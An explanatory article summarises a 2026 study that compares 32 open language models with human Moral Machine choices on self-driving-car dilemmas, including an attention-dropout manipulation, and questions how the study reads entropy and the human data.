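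The best-known human data on moral dilemmas come from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about self-driving cars with failed brakes. People had to choose which of two groups to save, with no "unsure" option. *Dropouts in Confidence* (Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues, 2026) compared these data with the choices of 32 open models. It calculated how strongly nine features, such as age or the number of people, affected human and model choices, and measured the distance between the two sets of effects.

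Humans and models both made binary choices in that comparison, but Kwon and colleagues also examined the models' probabilities. Confidence varied more between models than between kinds of dilemma. They then randomly disabled parts of each model's attention mechanism while it answered. At the higher of two settings, 24 of the 32 models moved closer to the human results.

Kwon and colleagues attribute this to greater uncertainty, but in their experiment average uncertainty within scenarios hardly changed, while total entropy rose. They split a model's total entropy into uncertainty within scenarios and differences between them. A model that is 99% sure of "Case 1" every time has a total entropy of 0.08 bits. One that is certain of "Case 1" in half of the scenarios and "Case 2" in the rest has a total of 1 bit, without ever being uncertain. The models may have improved partly by favoring one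 case number less.

The human data are similarly ambiguous. Kwon and colleagues describe people as highly uncertain about whether a car should swerve or stay on course, because this feature had little effect on their choices overall. But two firmly opposed groups would produce the same result, and without an "unsure" option, the data can't show whether an uncertain model resembles individual people or only their average.
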